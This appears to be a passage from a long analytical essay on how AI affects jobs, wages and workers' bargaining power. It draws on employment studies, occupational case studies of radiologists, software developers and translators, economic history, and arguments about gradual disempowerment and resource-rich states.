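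Travel agents show what happens when a bundle is weak. Customers could easily book flights without them, and the number of agents is now more than 60% below its peak around 2000. Those who remain plan complicated and expensive trips, and average weekly earnings at travel agencies have risen from 87% of the private-sector average to 99%. Garicano says machines took over the weak part of the job and left agents the strong part. But premise 5 is about the number of jobs as well as pay, and most of these jobs disappeared. Average earnings may also have risen partly because the worst-paid agents left.

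Garicano adds that organisations need people with authority as well as skills. A building contract may set a completion date without specifying what happens when the electrician and the plumber need the same wall on the same day. Someone has to decide, and the loser has to accept the decision. He argues that this is easier when the decision-maker can be sued or fired and will have to face the same colleagues next week. AI could in principle acquire such standing, but the courts, licences and registries that support it for people took centuries to build.

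This is a stronger argument than a list of things AI can't do, because it doesn't require AI to stop improving. It also gives a role to framing problems, which is part of deciding what a contract left open. But many of the jobs it protects survive because they mix thinking with social and physical work. Markus' Academy's *Luis Garicano on AI and Messy Jobs* (2026) reports that Garicano expects most careers to be of this mixed kind, with only a few percent of jobs in the part of the economy where AI does nearly everything. His forecast is not a result of the two-task model.

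In this theory, bundles hold together because coordination is difficult, so the protection could fail if AI makes coordination easier, as it may. An AI that had read every patient's file and listened to every meeting could take over a task halfway through without anyone explaining it. Garicano regards this unbundling as the real threat to workers. Owens reports Garicano's finding that productivity rises most when firms break jobs apart, but that wages can fall as a result. Suppose 100 hospital coordinators spend half their time writing to patients and half talking to them. If AI takes over the writing, the same people have time for twice as many conversations. Unless the hospital wants that many, it can employ fewer coordinators or pay them less.

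Gans (2026), in *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation*, finds that a strong bundle can also preserve a top job while eliminating the less expert job that used to include the automated task. The hospital might keep its senior planner, who knows the surgeons and is responsible for the timetable, and stop hiring the juniors who used to prepare the figures.

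## What has happened to jobs and wages so far

Employers have had generative AI for four years, so data on jobs and pay can now help test premise 5. Smith (2026), in *AI keeps stubbornly refusing to take our jobs*, points out that the share of Americans of prime working age who have jobs is close to its highest ever. But employment has fallen among young people in the occupations where AI can do most of the work.

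### Young workers in exposed occupations

The best-known evidence on young workers comes from the records of ADP, the largest payroll company in the United States. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) tracks 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month from January 2021 to June 2026, all at firms that used ADP throughout. The records are detailed enough to study small groups, such as customer service staff in their early twenties, for which national surveys have too few respondents.

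The study ranks occupations by their exposure to AI. *AI and Labor Market Trends* (Chandar, 2026) explains exposure as a combination of which tasks a job involves and how well AI can do them. Mathematicians, court reporters and proofreaders are among the most exposed. The scores measure what AI could do, so many employers in an exposed occupation may hardly use it.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues divided occupations into five groups by exposure. They then compared workers aged 22 to 25 in the two most exposed groups with workers of the same age in the other three. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment fell by about 11% in the more exposed occupations and grew by about 10% in the less exposed ones. So for every 100 young workers that each set of occupations had at the start, one now had 89 and the other 110:

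89 ÷ 110 = 0.81

Employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace. Older workers showed no comparable gap. By the same measure, the shortfall was 15% in July 2025, the last month covered by the study's first version. That version's headline figure was 13%, from a statistical model that removed changes affecting a whole firm. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries dashboard*, which updates the results monthly, reported in October 2026 that the decline among young workers in exposed occupations was still deepening.

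The gap opened mainly because firms hired fewer young people, not because they dismissed more of them. Base pay changed little, but the payroll data leave out bonuses and shares, which matter most in well-paid jobs exposed to AI.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues also used Anthropic's data on what people ask its Claude models to do. Sometimes people hand over a whole task, and sometimes they work through it with the AI. For workers aged 22 to 25, employment growth was about 10 percentage points lower in occupations where use of Claude leaned one standard deviation further towards handing tasks over. For workers in their forties, growth was about 2.4 points higher where use leaned one standard deviation further towards working together. This fits the idea that AI complements experienced people, but the effect for workers in their forties is small.

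A large employment gap among young workers can have almost no effect on total employment, so it could easily go unnoticed in national figures even if AI caused all of it. Workers aged 22 to 25 made up 7.4% of the dashboard's sample in November 2022, and about 57% of those in the study worked in the two most exposed groups. Young workers in those groups were therefore roughly 4.2 of every 100 workers. If their employment had grown by 10% instead of falling by 11%, there would be about 0.9 more jobs for every 100 that existed at the start.

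### Other explanations for the gap

Several other things affected the American job market at about the same time, including interest rates, which began to rise in March 2022. Higher rates tend to discourage hiring, but the occupations they hurt most, such as construction, tend to have little exposure to AI. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjusted for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates, the gap between the fifths of occupations most and least exposed to AI barely changed, from 17.9 to 17.8 percentage points. Their measure relies on data from before 2020 and mainly reflects industries that produce goods, so it may understate how much higher rates hurt office work. Still, the gap kept growing long after rates had peaked.

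Technology firms also hired heavily during the pandemic and then cut back. From 2022, American tax law no longer let firms deduct the full cost of developing software immediately, which may have discouraged them from hiring programmers. If either explained the gap, it should mostly disappear when the researchers leave out the affected firms and jobs. But leaving out computer occupations hardly changes the gap, and leaving out technology firms narrows it only slightly.

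The pandemic could have distorted the figures more broadly. Young workers in exposed occupations did unusually well in 2020, when people with office jobs could work from home, so the later decline might be a return to normal. But compared with the least exposed workers, they gained about 13 points by mid-2020 and have since lost about 30, which leaves them about 17 points below their position in 2018–2019.

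They had lost all of their pandemic advantage by November 2022, before ChatGPT existed, so ChatGPT can't have caused that part of the decline. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab found that, with the broadest set of controls, the decline becomes statistically significant only in 2024, and it says earlier declines probably had other causes.

Torsten Slok of the investment firm Apollo Global Management blames young people's difficulty finding work on a labour market in which firms hire and fire few people, according to Fortune (2026). This would hurt young people most, because they must be hired before they can benefit from job security. Hiring has slowed for workers of all ages, but among the young, a gap in hiring between occupations more and less exposed to AI opened after 2022. A similar gap in employment appears among workers aged 18 to 21 and in jobs that don't require a degree, so graduates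 arriving at a bad time doesn't fully explain it.

Education is harder to rule out as an explanation. Exposed occupations employ many more graduates, and schooling suffered during the pandemic. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjusted for the share of graduates in each occupation, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths fell from about 18 points to 9. In another sample, it fell from 19 points to 6 and was no longer statistically significant. We can't tell from the payroll data whether the adjustment removes the effect of a separate problem among graduates or part of AI's own effect, which could happen if AI is best at the kind of knowledge that people learn from textbooks.

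The gap is also much smaller in the American Community Survey, a large government survey. Between 2022 and 2024, young workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell behind those in the least exposed fifth by 2.2 points there, compared with 13.2 in the payroll sample. The gap was similar in both sources for professional, information and financial services, at more than 20 points. The results differ mainly for education, health care and public administration, partly because the Census Bureau changed how it weights the survey. The 19% shortfall is therefore a poor estimate for the whole country, but a large decline in young people's office jobs seems real.

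Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) say in their summary of the update, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, that they cannot yet tell how much of the decline AI caused.

### Studies that find little effect

The payroll study has data on which jobs AI could affect but not on which firms use it. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) had both for Denmark. For *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, they surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in late 2024, in 11 highly exposed occupations, including accountants, software developers, journalists and office clerks. They linked the answers to government records of everyone's earnings and hours up to December 2024.

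The researchers measured how workers' earnings and hours changed after AI chatbots arrived, and compared workers who used the chatbots with similar workers who didn't. If both groups' earnings rose by 6%, for example, the estimated effect would be zero. The actual estimates were close to zero, and they rule out an average effect of more than 2% on earnings or hours in either direction, even among people who used chatbots every day or said the tools saved them a lot of time.

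Employment of young workers in exposed occupations also fell in Denmark, but no more at workplaces that encouraged staff to use chatbots than at those that didn't. This is the best reason to doubt that AI caused the decline in either country. If AI were replacing trainees, we would expect the firms that used it most to hire the fewest.

Both studies could be right. The Danish records stop in December 2024, when AI agents were far weaker than they are now, and much of the decline in the United States came later. Comparing firms can also miss an effect that reaches all of them. A Danish accounting firm without a chatbot might stop hiring trainees because it expects AI to do their work in two years, or because its clients already use AI for simple questions. Comparing it with a firm that has a chatbot would then show no difference in hiring, although AI had reduced hiring at both.

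American unemployment figures are reassuring too. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, examined June, July and August 2026, when a new class of graduates was looking for work. Unemployment among recent graduates didn't jump from earlier summers, and didn't rise significantly relative to older graduates or young people without degrees. Including people who wanted a job but weren't looking for one added nearly two percentage points to the rate, but this broader rate didn't increase significantly either.

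This is more consistent with the payroll study than it might seem, because a graduate who hoped to become a financial analyst but now works in a warehouse isn't unemployed. In ADP's records, young people's employment fell in exposed occupations and grew in less exposed ones, leaving the total about 2% lower. Some graduates may therefore have found work outside the field they trained for.

Fairlie and Wu found some evidence that unemployment in 2026 was higher in occupations people can do from home. Remote work may make it harder for a firm to train someone new, and the jobs people can do from home are often the ones AI can do. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find that the gap remains when they adjust for remote work, but researchers using data from online professional profiles find that the same adjustment shrinks it considerably.

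The evidence on pay is also mixed so far. ProMarket describes research in which employment rose by about 4% where AI needed human collaboration. Where AI could work independently, employment showed no significant change but total wages fell slightly. By contrast, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that employment fell while base pay barely changed. The two studies may measure different things, since total wages include more than base salaries.

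Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* concludes that the evidence is inconclusive and that claims of harm to particular groups are premature. The studies largely agree that total employment in jobs exposed to AI has not declined widely, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite the Yale Budget Lab among those who have found this. Brookings seems right that the cause of the decline in young workers' employment is still unclear, but too cautious about whether the decline is real, since it now appears in records from two countries.

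### Why few people have lost their jobs

Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn’t AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* (November 2026) argues that forecasters move too quickly from what AI can do to what employers will do. Even if AI can perform a task, forecasters need to ask whether a firm can separate it from the rest of the job, what the worker would do instead, and who gets the savings. The article draws on *Messy Jobs*, by Garicano and his co-authors, for this argument.

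Smith offers a different reason in his September 2026 essay. He uses a framework from the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, in which automation takes over some tasks, increases demand for the remaining ones by raising productivity, and creates new tasks for people. Smith thinks people in the technology industry notice only the first effect. He points out that tariffs and the Iran war should have reduced American employment, and suggests that AI may be helping to keep it up.

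AI may be creating jobs, but perhaps not the kind that the problem-solver prediction requires. Companies are spending enormous sums on data centres, which need workers to pour concrete, install cooling and wire the buildings. These jobs support total employment while construction lasts, but they don't show that office workers have moved from carrying out tasks to framing problems.

Growth in exposed occupations has also been weak. Richardson, ADP's chief economist, reports in *Canaries Dashboard*, a summary of the July 2026 figures, that employment in highly exposed occupations was only 0.1% higher than a year earlier, compared with 1.1% in the least exposed ones. AEI's *The AI jobs bloodbath that keeps getting postponed* finds that routine clerical jobs are shrinking while jobs that mix technical work with judgment are growing. This fits the prediction, but counts of job titles don't show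 whether the work itself has changed, so it helps to look at particular occupations.

### Radiologists

In 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who later won a Nobel prize, said that people should stop training radiologists. He thought it was obvious that AI would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. Hospitals now have AI tools that spot possible tumours, flag urgent scans, measure organs and help draft reports, and the American College of Radiology lists more than 500 such products with regulatory clearance. Yet Chicago Booth Review reports that demand for radiologists has risen, and that some hospitals and imaging centres are so short of them that they have backlogs of more than a month.

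Pay has risen as well. Deena Mousa, writing in the magazine Works in Progress in 2025, put American radiologists' average income at $520,000, about 48% more than in 2015. Prices rose by roughly a third over the same period, so the real increase was much smaller.

This is strong evidence against Hinton's advice but weaker evidence that AI complements radiologists. An ageing population needs more scans, and radiologists take many years to train, so there would probably be a shortage even without AI. To show that AI had made radiologists more valuable, researchers would have to compare similar hospitals that adopted it at different times.

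It is also unclear whether the job has moved towards judgment, because it already involved so much. A radiologist checks an abnormality against the patient's history, decides how urgent it is, discusses it with other doctors and signs the report. In a 2012 study of three hospitals, cited by Mousa, radiologists spent only 36% of their time interpreting images. If a similar study today found 20%, with the difference going to difficult cases and conversations with surgeons, that would support the prediction. If radiologists still spent 36% of their time on images but read twice as many, AI would have made them faster at execution without changing the job much.

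### Software developers

Software developers are the most important case, because AI has taken over more of the execution in their work than in almost any other job. According to Smith, their share of American employment is near its highest ever and rising steeply. He also reports that some organisations that expected to replace many engineers with AI have had to hire them back.

ADP Research found that the United States employed fewer software developers in January 2024 than it had six years earlier. AI agents that could write whole programs mostly came after that date, so they can't explain the decline. Developers' share of employment rose as the agents improved, which counts against the prediction that agents would quickly eliminate the profession.

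In software development, job growth has gone to people with experience. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's figures show large declines in employment among developers aged 22 to 25, smaller declines among those in their late twenties and early thirties, and growth among older developers. Customer service shows a similar pattern. But age makes little difference among stock clerks, and employment has grown most among the youngest home health aides.

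Young developers' base pay rose somewhat faster than older developers' after ChatGPT appeared, though the difference has since narrowed. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that the faster rise may partly reflect a change in who was employed rather than raises. Suppose a firm employs two junior developers, one on $90,000 and one on $130,000, and doesn't replace the lower-paid one when they leave. Its average junior pay rises from $110,000 to $130,000 without anyone getting a raise.

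Developers are also the group whose work has most visibly moved in the predicted direction. Smith describes engineers who write less code and spend more time working out what to ask AI for (framing), checking that it wrote what they wanted (verification), and fitting the result into products. Others look for new applications of AI, which is close to problem finding.

Smith describes this work but doesn't measure how many hours go to each kind. Like Google DeepMind's figure for code changes, this description doesn't separate framing problems from making up for AI's weaknesses. Some of the demand also comes from building AI, and could fall if investment in AI fell.

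### Translators

Translators can move from doing the work to checking it and end up worse off. In post-editing, software produces a draft and a translator corrects it. Agencies commonly pay less per word for this than for translating from scratch. Suppose a translator used to earn 12 cents a word for 2,500 words a day, or $300. At 6 cents a word for post-editing, the translator has to correct 5,000 words a day to earn the same. That may be possible if the draft is good, but when it is fluent but often subtly wrong, the translator has to compare every sentence with the original and may earn less for more tiring work.

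The economists Carl Benedikt Frey and Pedro Llanos-Paredes (2025), in *Lost in Translation*, compared parts of the United States where people used Google Translate more and less. They estimate that without machine translation, the country would have gained about 28,000 more translation jobs between 2010 and 2023. So the profession kept growing, but machine translation was slowing its growth long before most people had heard of ChatGPT.

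Some translators have lost income too, at least in Britain. When the Society of Authors, a trade union, surveyed its members in early 2024, 36% of the translators who replied said they had already lost work to generative AI, and 43% said it had reduced the income from their work. People with a grievance may have been more likely to reply, so these shares are probably too high for the profession as a whole. But official American figures may miss such losses, because they combine translators with interpreters, who work with speech, and the wage figures exclude the self-employed.

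Some translation is closer to framing a problem. A translator adapting an advertising campaign for Mexico may have to tell the client that a joke doesn't work and suggest a different idea. Such work could become more valuable as routine translation gets cheaper. But most clients who need a washing machine manual in Spanish already know what they want, and only need someone to check the translation for errors before it is printed.

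The same thing has happened to some writers. In June 2024 the BBC described a copywriter who had led a team of more than 60 writers and editors. His company gave more and more of the writing to AI and eventually dismissed everyone else on the team, leaving him to edit the AI's articles so that they sounded human. This single case fits the prediction's wording, in that AI did the execution and a person checked the result, but the company needed only one person to do the checking.

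Checking seems to pay well when few people can do it and mistakes can do serious harm. A hospital needs a qualified radiologist to sign a report, and a missed cancer can kill the patient. Many more people can correct a product description, and few customers will notice if it is clumsy. In Autor and Thompson's terms, radiologists may be closer to the accounting clerks, and translators to the inventory clerks, whose jobs lost their most expert tasks.

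### Measuring what people do at work

If millions of people lose their jobs and can't find others, employment data can show that premise 5 has failed. But the data can't show that people are becoming problem solvers. If the hospital still employs its 40 analysts and planners in 2027, they might be finding better ways to treat patients, or they might equally be correcting AI's spreadsheets or doing the same work as in 2022 because nobody has reorganised the department.

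Falling junior hiring is also consistent with the prediction. Junior jobs are mostly execution, so if the prediction is right, employers will want fewer of them in their old form. The prediction becomes doubtful if employers don't create other jobs in which beginners can frame problems and check answers, or if the lack of apprenticeships leaves too few people able to do that work later.

The Danish survey comes closest to measuring the change directly. About 8% of chatbot users had taken on new tasks because of the tools at workplaces that did not promote them, and about 17% at workplaces that did, so more than four in five users reported no new tasks. The new tasks included drafting content with AI, reviewing its output, and fitting AI into office work, for example by writing a policy on its use. Reviewing output is verification, and deciding how an office should use AI involves some framing,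 but drafting content is still execution.

Most users also said they spent the time AI saved them on other tasks in their job. The prediction was coming true in Denmark by late 2024 if those tasks were finding and framing problems, but not if they were writing more emails and reports.

Another hopeful sign in the Danish records is that chatbot users were more likely to have changed occupation, and those who did tended to move into better-paid work. The earnings of those who switched grew 12 percentage points faster than other employed workers'. But ambitious people may be more likely both to try a new tool and to look for a better job, so AI may not be the cause. Too few chatbot users switched to raise the group's average earnings.

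Ordinary time-use surveys don't help much, because they rarely ask what people do at work. The American Time Use Survey, for example, has people account for a whole day but records time in their main job as one activity. Britain's Skills and Employment Survey is more useful because it asks workers how important it is in their job to spot problems, work out their causes and think of solutions. If the importance workers gave to these activities rose fastest in the occupations that had adopted AI most, that would be the first good evidence for the prediction from a whole economy. But an activity can be important without taking up much of the day, so researchers would also need to know how many hours workers spend solving problems.

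Several thousand people in occupations exposed to AI could keep a work diary for a few weeks each year. At random moments during the week, they would record what they were doing, whether it was finding a problem, framing it, carrying out a solution or checking the result, and who had set the goal. Researchers could link the diaries to pay records, as Humlum and Vestergaard did with their survey, and compare people whose employers adopted AI at different times.

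The prediction that people will become problem solvers would be right if most workers, not only senior ones, spent the hours AI saved on execution mainly on finding and framing problems, and if their pay held up. If the hospital's analysts spent those hours mainly correcting drafts at a lower rate of pay, the same thing would have happened to them as to the translators.

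## Who chooses the problems and who gets the gains

Premise 6 is that workers get a share of the gains from AI and a say in what is done. It could be false even if the other five premises are true. The hospital might keep all 40 of its analysts and planners, and they might spend their days framing problems and checking AI's timetables. But the finance director could tell them to look only for savings, and the hospital's owners could keep all the money saved.

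### Why an employer would let workers frame problems

Harry Braverman (1974), in *Labor and Monopoly Capital*, argued that modern management separates the planning of work, or "conception", from its execution and reserves the planning for managers. Jacobin's *A Half-Century of Harry Braverman's Labor and Monopoly Capital* (2025) describes him as a Depression-era metalworker and committed socialist. He compared modern jobs with those of skilled craftsmen, who decided how to make a part and then made it. Under the "scientific management" of the engineer Frederick Taylor, managers studied how craftsmen worked, moved the planning into an office and sent instructions back to the workshop.

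This gave employers more control and lower costs. Suppose a machinist earns $40 an hour and spends two hours of an eight-hour day planning and six following the plan. The day costs the firm $320. If a planner does the first two hours at $40 an hour and someone less skilled does the other six at $20 an hour, it costs $200. The firm also no longer has to rely on the machinist to say how long a job should take.

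When firms brought in new machines, they chose who did the planning. One of Braverman's examples is the numerically controlled machine tool, which cuts metal by following coded instructions. Machinists could have learned to write the code, but firms generally gave that work to programmers in an office and left the machinist to load and watch the machine. Hospitals that use AI agents face a similar choice. They could have the nurse who noticed the wasted appointments write the agent's instructions, or they could reserve that job for a small planning team.

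Braverman expected the same to happen to office work, but the record since then is mixed. When computers took over accounting clerks' arithmetic, for example, the clerks' remaining work required more expertise. Managers also often leave decisions to workers because nobody can write instructions for every situation. In 1977 the economist Andrew Friedman called this strategy "responsible autonomy", as opposed to direct control.

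AI makes it easier both to let workers solve problems they choose and to have managers do it for them. If a hospital can test a nurse's idea in an hour, it has less reason to make her submit a business case first. But managers used to rely on her judgment partly because they couldn't see what happened on the ward. Software that summarises every complaint and conversation lets them find the problem themselves and send her the solution.

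Some employers are using AI to direct work from the top. In April 2025, Tobi Lütke, chief executive of the e-commerce company Shopify, told staff that he expected all of them to use AI and that performance reviews would include questions about it. Teams that wanted more people would first have to show why AI couldn't do the work. At the software company that doubled its code output, engineers told their AI agents what to do, but an executive had set the overall target and chosen to measure it by the number of pull requests, which counts code changes whether or not anybody needed them.

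Many employers also monitor work with software. *Algorithmic management in the workplace*, a 2025 OECD survey of more than 6,000 firms in six countries, found that 90% of American firms used at least one program to instruct, monitor or evaluate workers, compared with an average of 79% in the four European countries and 40% in Japan. The survey also counted simple programs, such as those that record working hours, so these figures don't show how many firms monitor people with AI.

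Some evidence supports the other side. Huang says he deliberately leaves his instructions incomplete so that Nvidia's staff can improve on them, and Smith describes engineers who now look for new uses of AI. But most of these workers are skilled engineers whom employers compete to hire. Their freedom may come from their bargaining power, which AI could weaken.

### The Turing Trap

In *The Turing Trap*, the economist Erik Brynjolfsson (2022) explains how this could happen. The title refers to Alan Turing's test of whether a machine can imitate a person. If AI helps people do things they couldn't do before, employers still need them, so they can insist on a share of what they produce. They lose that bargaining power if AI imitates what they already do, because employers can then replace them. Society could still choose to share the wealth, but if those who controlled the technology changed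 their minds, people who were no longer needed would be trapped, because they would lack the power to improve their position.

Much of this argument is about who owns knowledge. Suppose the hospital's booking clerk is the only person who knows which surgeons run late and which patients need a reminder. The hospital can't take that knowledge from her or sell it, so she can ask for more money or object to a bad timetable. If an AI learns the same things from three years of her corrections, the hospital or its software supplier can own that knowledge. Brynjolfsson draws on the theory of incomplete contracts. Because no contract can cover every situation, whoever controls something indispensable has more influence over what the contract leaves open.

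Brynjolfsson thinks technologists, businesspeople and policymakers all have too much incentive to favor AI that imitates people. Researchers find it easier to copy a human ability than to invent a useful new one, and managers find it easier to replace one step than to redesign a business. Taxes add to the incentive to replace workers. Suppose two firms each make $1 billion in profit with AI, one with 1,000 employees and the other with none. Both may owe the same corporate tax, but only the first firm and its employees pay tax on wages. In 2021, the top federal tax rate in the United States was 37% on wages and 20% on long-term capital gains. Brynjolfsson would at least end this difference and might tax wages more lightly than capital.

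He also argues that imitation produces less value in the long run. If the ancient Greeks had automated all the work they did, they would have had unlimited clay pots and tunics but no modern medicine. By his account, technology has mostly made people more productive over the past two centuries, and median pay for an hour's work has risen more than tenfold since 1820. He doesn't treat this as a guarantee. Economists once proposed that countries open up to trade and compensate the people who lost from it, but the winners gained power and didn't compensate the losers.

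The same tool can give some workers new abilities and replace others. An AI that builds timetables lets a nurse do something she couldn't do before, but it also replaces the analyst who used to build them. Brynjolfsson acknowledges in a note that the two effects can be tricky to distinguish in practice, which is partly why he prefers broad tax and training incentives to rules about particular technologies.

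### What happened to earlier workers

In their 2023 book *Power and Progress*, the economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson use history to argue that new technology has made most people richer only when it was developed in ways that helped workers and when workers had enough power to claim a share of the gains. Past prosperity, they write in a passage quoted by Dawn, was not the result of "automatic, guaranteed gains of technological progress".

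In medieval Europe, according to the MIT Shaping the Future of Work Initiative, the nobility took the wealth from better farming and built cathedrals with it while peasants stayed close to starvation. In the American South, the cotton gin, a machine that separates cotton fibre from seeds, made cotton far more profitable to grow. The South's cotton production rose from 1.5 million pounds in 1790 to 167.5 million in 1820, according to figures from Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson's *Power and Progress* cited in Open Letters Review. The machine increased demand for the labour of enslaved people, but they couldn't bargain or leave, so they got more forced labour and no wages.

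The history of British weavers is a closer parallel to AI. MIT Stone Center (2026) describes how machines first took over spinning, which made yarn cheaper and benefited the people who wove it by hand. Then factories adopted power looms, and handloom weavers' pay and working conditions got worse. The economist David Ricardo had believed that machinery would always help workers, but changed his mind after seeing this. *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* (Acemoglu and Johnson, 2024) reports that weavers' real wages didn't rise for decades, even though cotton had become one of the largest parts of the British economy. Workers who moved into the factories also had less autonomy and closer supervision.

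The weavers' experience supports premise 3, since their skill became more valuable when machines made the previous step cheap. It also shows how briefly that advantage might last. A hospital planner whose judgment is worth more because AI now builds the timetables could be in the same position as a weaver in the 1790s.

Acemoglu and Johnson want governments to encourage technology that creates new tasks for people. Noah Smith, in Noahpinion's *Book review*, isn't convinced that innovation needs to be steered away from automation. Steering is also difficult in practice. A government that opposed automation in 1780 might have blocked spinning machines, which replaced hand spinners but helped weavers, and few people could have known how long weavers would benefit.

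The MIT Shaping the Future of Work Initiative's *What can the early Industrial Revolution teach us about technology and work* concludes that workers will need political and bargaining power even if AI complements them. British law banned unions from 1799 to 1824, and most working men couldn't vote until later in the 19th century. These restrictions help explain why weavers got so little of the wealth from cotton, although competition from power looms would have hurt them anyway.

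### The falling labour share

American workers received 52.8% of business output outside farming in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest share since the series began in 1947, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). Popular Information's *A new low for American workers* reports that the share was 63.9% in early 2000. If workers still received that share of the same output, their total pay would be about 21% higher.

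The labour share was probably little different in the third quarter. FRED's *Nonfarm Business Sector* (2026) shows it 1.6% lower than a year earlier, when it was 53.8% according to Fortune (2026). Unless the earlier figure has been revised much, the share is now about 53%. Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) gives a lower number because it measures employees' pay and benefits as a share of the whole economy's income, so the two figures aren't comparable.

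Pay per hour rose by 3.7% in the year to the second quarter, and output per hour rose by 2.2%, so the labour cost per unit of output rose by about 1.4%. The labour share still fell by 1.8%, which implies that the price per unit of output rose by about 3.3%. Consumer prices rose slightly faster than pay, so an hour's pay bought 0.1% less than a year before. Profit per unit of output at nonfinancial corporations rose by 17.8%.

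So productivity rose, but workers' average purchasing power did not. This is a reason to doubt that workers will automatically share in AI's gains, but it doesn't show that AI caused the loss. Of the 11-point fall in the labour share, 10 points had already occurred by the third quarter of 2025, and much of that happened before generative AI existed. GDN Online attributes the long decline to weaker unions and to manufacturing moving overseas, with automation and potentially AI as more recent causes. Firms can also reduce the labour share by raising prices, without automating anything.

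### Who owns compute, models and data

A smaller labour share would matter less if most workers also owned a good deal of capital. Many Americans own some shares through their pensions, but the Federal Reserve estimates that the richest tenth of households hold roughly nine-tenths of all household-owned shares. A typical employee who lost their salary to AI therefore couldn't replace it with dividends.

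Ownership of compute has moved from governments and universities to companies. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), by Konstantin Pilz and colleagues, examined about 500 large AI computing systems, which make up part of the world's total. Companies' share of these systems' computing power rose from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025, and about three-quarters of the systems' total computing power was in the United States. Ownership of models is less concentrated than this suggests, because some developers let anyone download and run theirs. But a hospital that downloads a free model still has to buy or rent the computers to run it.

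People whose work AI learns from have had only limited success in claiming payment. In September 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 a book, to settle a lawsuit over pirated copies. But the judge had already ruled that training AI on books was lawful if the company had bought them, so the settlement didn't establish a general right to be paid. Employees usually have a weaker claim than authors, because what they write at work normally belongs to their employer. The best customer support agents in Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond's study had no such claim when an AI assistant spread their habits to colleagues.

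Some who predict that people will become problem solvers would do well even if premise 6 failed. Huang's company sells the chips, and Deloitte sells advice on reorganising work. Their interests may explain why they emphasise some premises, but don't show whether the prediction is true. AI companies can also profit from the opposite prediction, since an employer may pay more for software that replaces staff than for software that helps them. Amodei, whose company sells AI, has repeatedly warned of heavy job losses. Deloitte, despite its interest, called for a new negotiation between capital and labour.

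### Why institutions might stop serving people

Bargaining power also matters outside the firm. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could lose control of society without any AI seizing power. Their argument has six steps:

1. Economies, governments and cultures broadly produce what people want, but nothing guarantees that they will continue to.
2. People keep them on course deliberately, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. They also do so without trying, because these systems can't run without human work and thought.
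3. If AI replaces that work and thought, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Some institutions already reward things that harm people, and AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
5. The systems affect one another, so harm spreads. For example, a company that profits from replacing workers can use the money to lobby against rules that protect them.
6. If this goes far enough, people can no longer command resources or influence what happens, and may struggle even to survive.

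The second and most original step in the argument is that a government needs people to pay taxes, serve in the army and run its offices, which gives them influence over it. Soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, and officials can delay an order they think is wrong. If AI did these jobs and supplied most tax revenue, a government could ignore its citizens more easily. Kulveit and colleagues say this influence is easy to overlook because we have never seen a society without it.

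In their fifth step, they explain why they don't think redistribution is enough. Suppose AI replaces most workers and the government taxes its owners to pay everyone an income. The government would no longer rely on citizens for funding, which had given it a reason to listen to them, and it could threaten to stop their payments. The policy would solve the economic problem by making everyone depend more on politics, which is also under pressure from AI. People might live comfortably for a long time and still have little control over what the economy is for.

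Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine argue more narrowly in *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), a series of essays, that governments and companies invest in people mainly because people bring in money or can threaten their power. Technology companies provide free meals and laundry to compete for engineers. States build schools partly because educated workers pay more tax. If AI did the work, both reasons for investing in people would weaken.

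This changes the usual argument about jobs that people will always prefer a human to do. Parents may want human teachers, but Drago and Laine point out that somebody still has to pay for the school. To tell whether the curse is developing, they suggest tracking the share of government revenue that comes from corporate taxes, which was 11.5% in the average OECD country in 2022. If it rises towards the share that oil states get from oil, governments will depend much less on taxing people's work.

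The likelihood of any of this is very uncertain. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, the economist Jean-Paul Carvalho (2025) describes a similar breakdown of democratic institutions as a "tail risk", an unlikely but very serious outcome, and thinks AI could also bring abundance and unprecedented freedom. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that accounts of gradual disempowerment assume uninterrupted progress in AI. That assumption is questionable, because if millions of people lost their incomes, the resulting unrest or fall in spending could interrupt the investment AI depends on.

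### The evidence from resource-rich states

Some governments already get much of their money from natural resources rather than their citizens' work. Resource-rich countries tend to have slower growth and more poverty, a pattern economists call the resource curse. Both groups of writers treat these countries as a partial preview of an economy run by AI.

Drago and Laine cite research by Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog that compares Oman and Equatorial Guinea. Eibl and Hertog report that both countries earned a little over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. Each had had a single autocratic ruler since the 1970s. In Oman, deaths of young children fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, they fell from 263 to 109, and most people remained extremely poor. Eibl and Hertog explain the difference by arguing that rulers who faced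 a credible threat of revolt spent money on their people to prevent one.

So resource wealth doesn't determine how a government treats its people. But Drago and Laine doubt that Oman's route would work with AI, because better surveillance and autonomous weapons could make revolts much less threatening to rulers. A ruler who had bought off the population could also return to repression later.

Norway is the best counterexample. It gets about 30% of its government revenue from oil, yet it is among the richest and most democratic countries. Its national fund holds more than $1.7 trillion, or over $300,000 per person. Norway had been a stable democracy with an honest civil service for decades before it found oil. Research by Masi and Ricciuti, which Drago and Laine cite, suggests that this order matters. Most countries they studied became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that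 were already fairly democratic did not.

This is encouraging for today's democracies, which would also have their institutions in place before AI replaced most work. But Norway isn't a full test, because its government still gets about 70% of its revenue from other sources and needs Norwegians to run its hospitals, teach its children and serve in its army. No country has yet had to maintain a democracy while hardly needing its citizens' labour.

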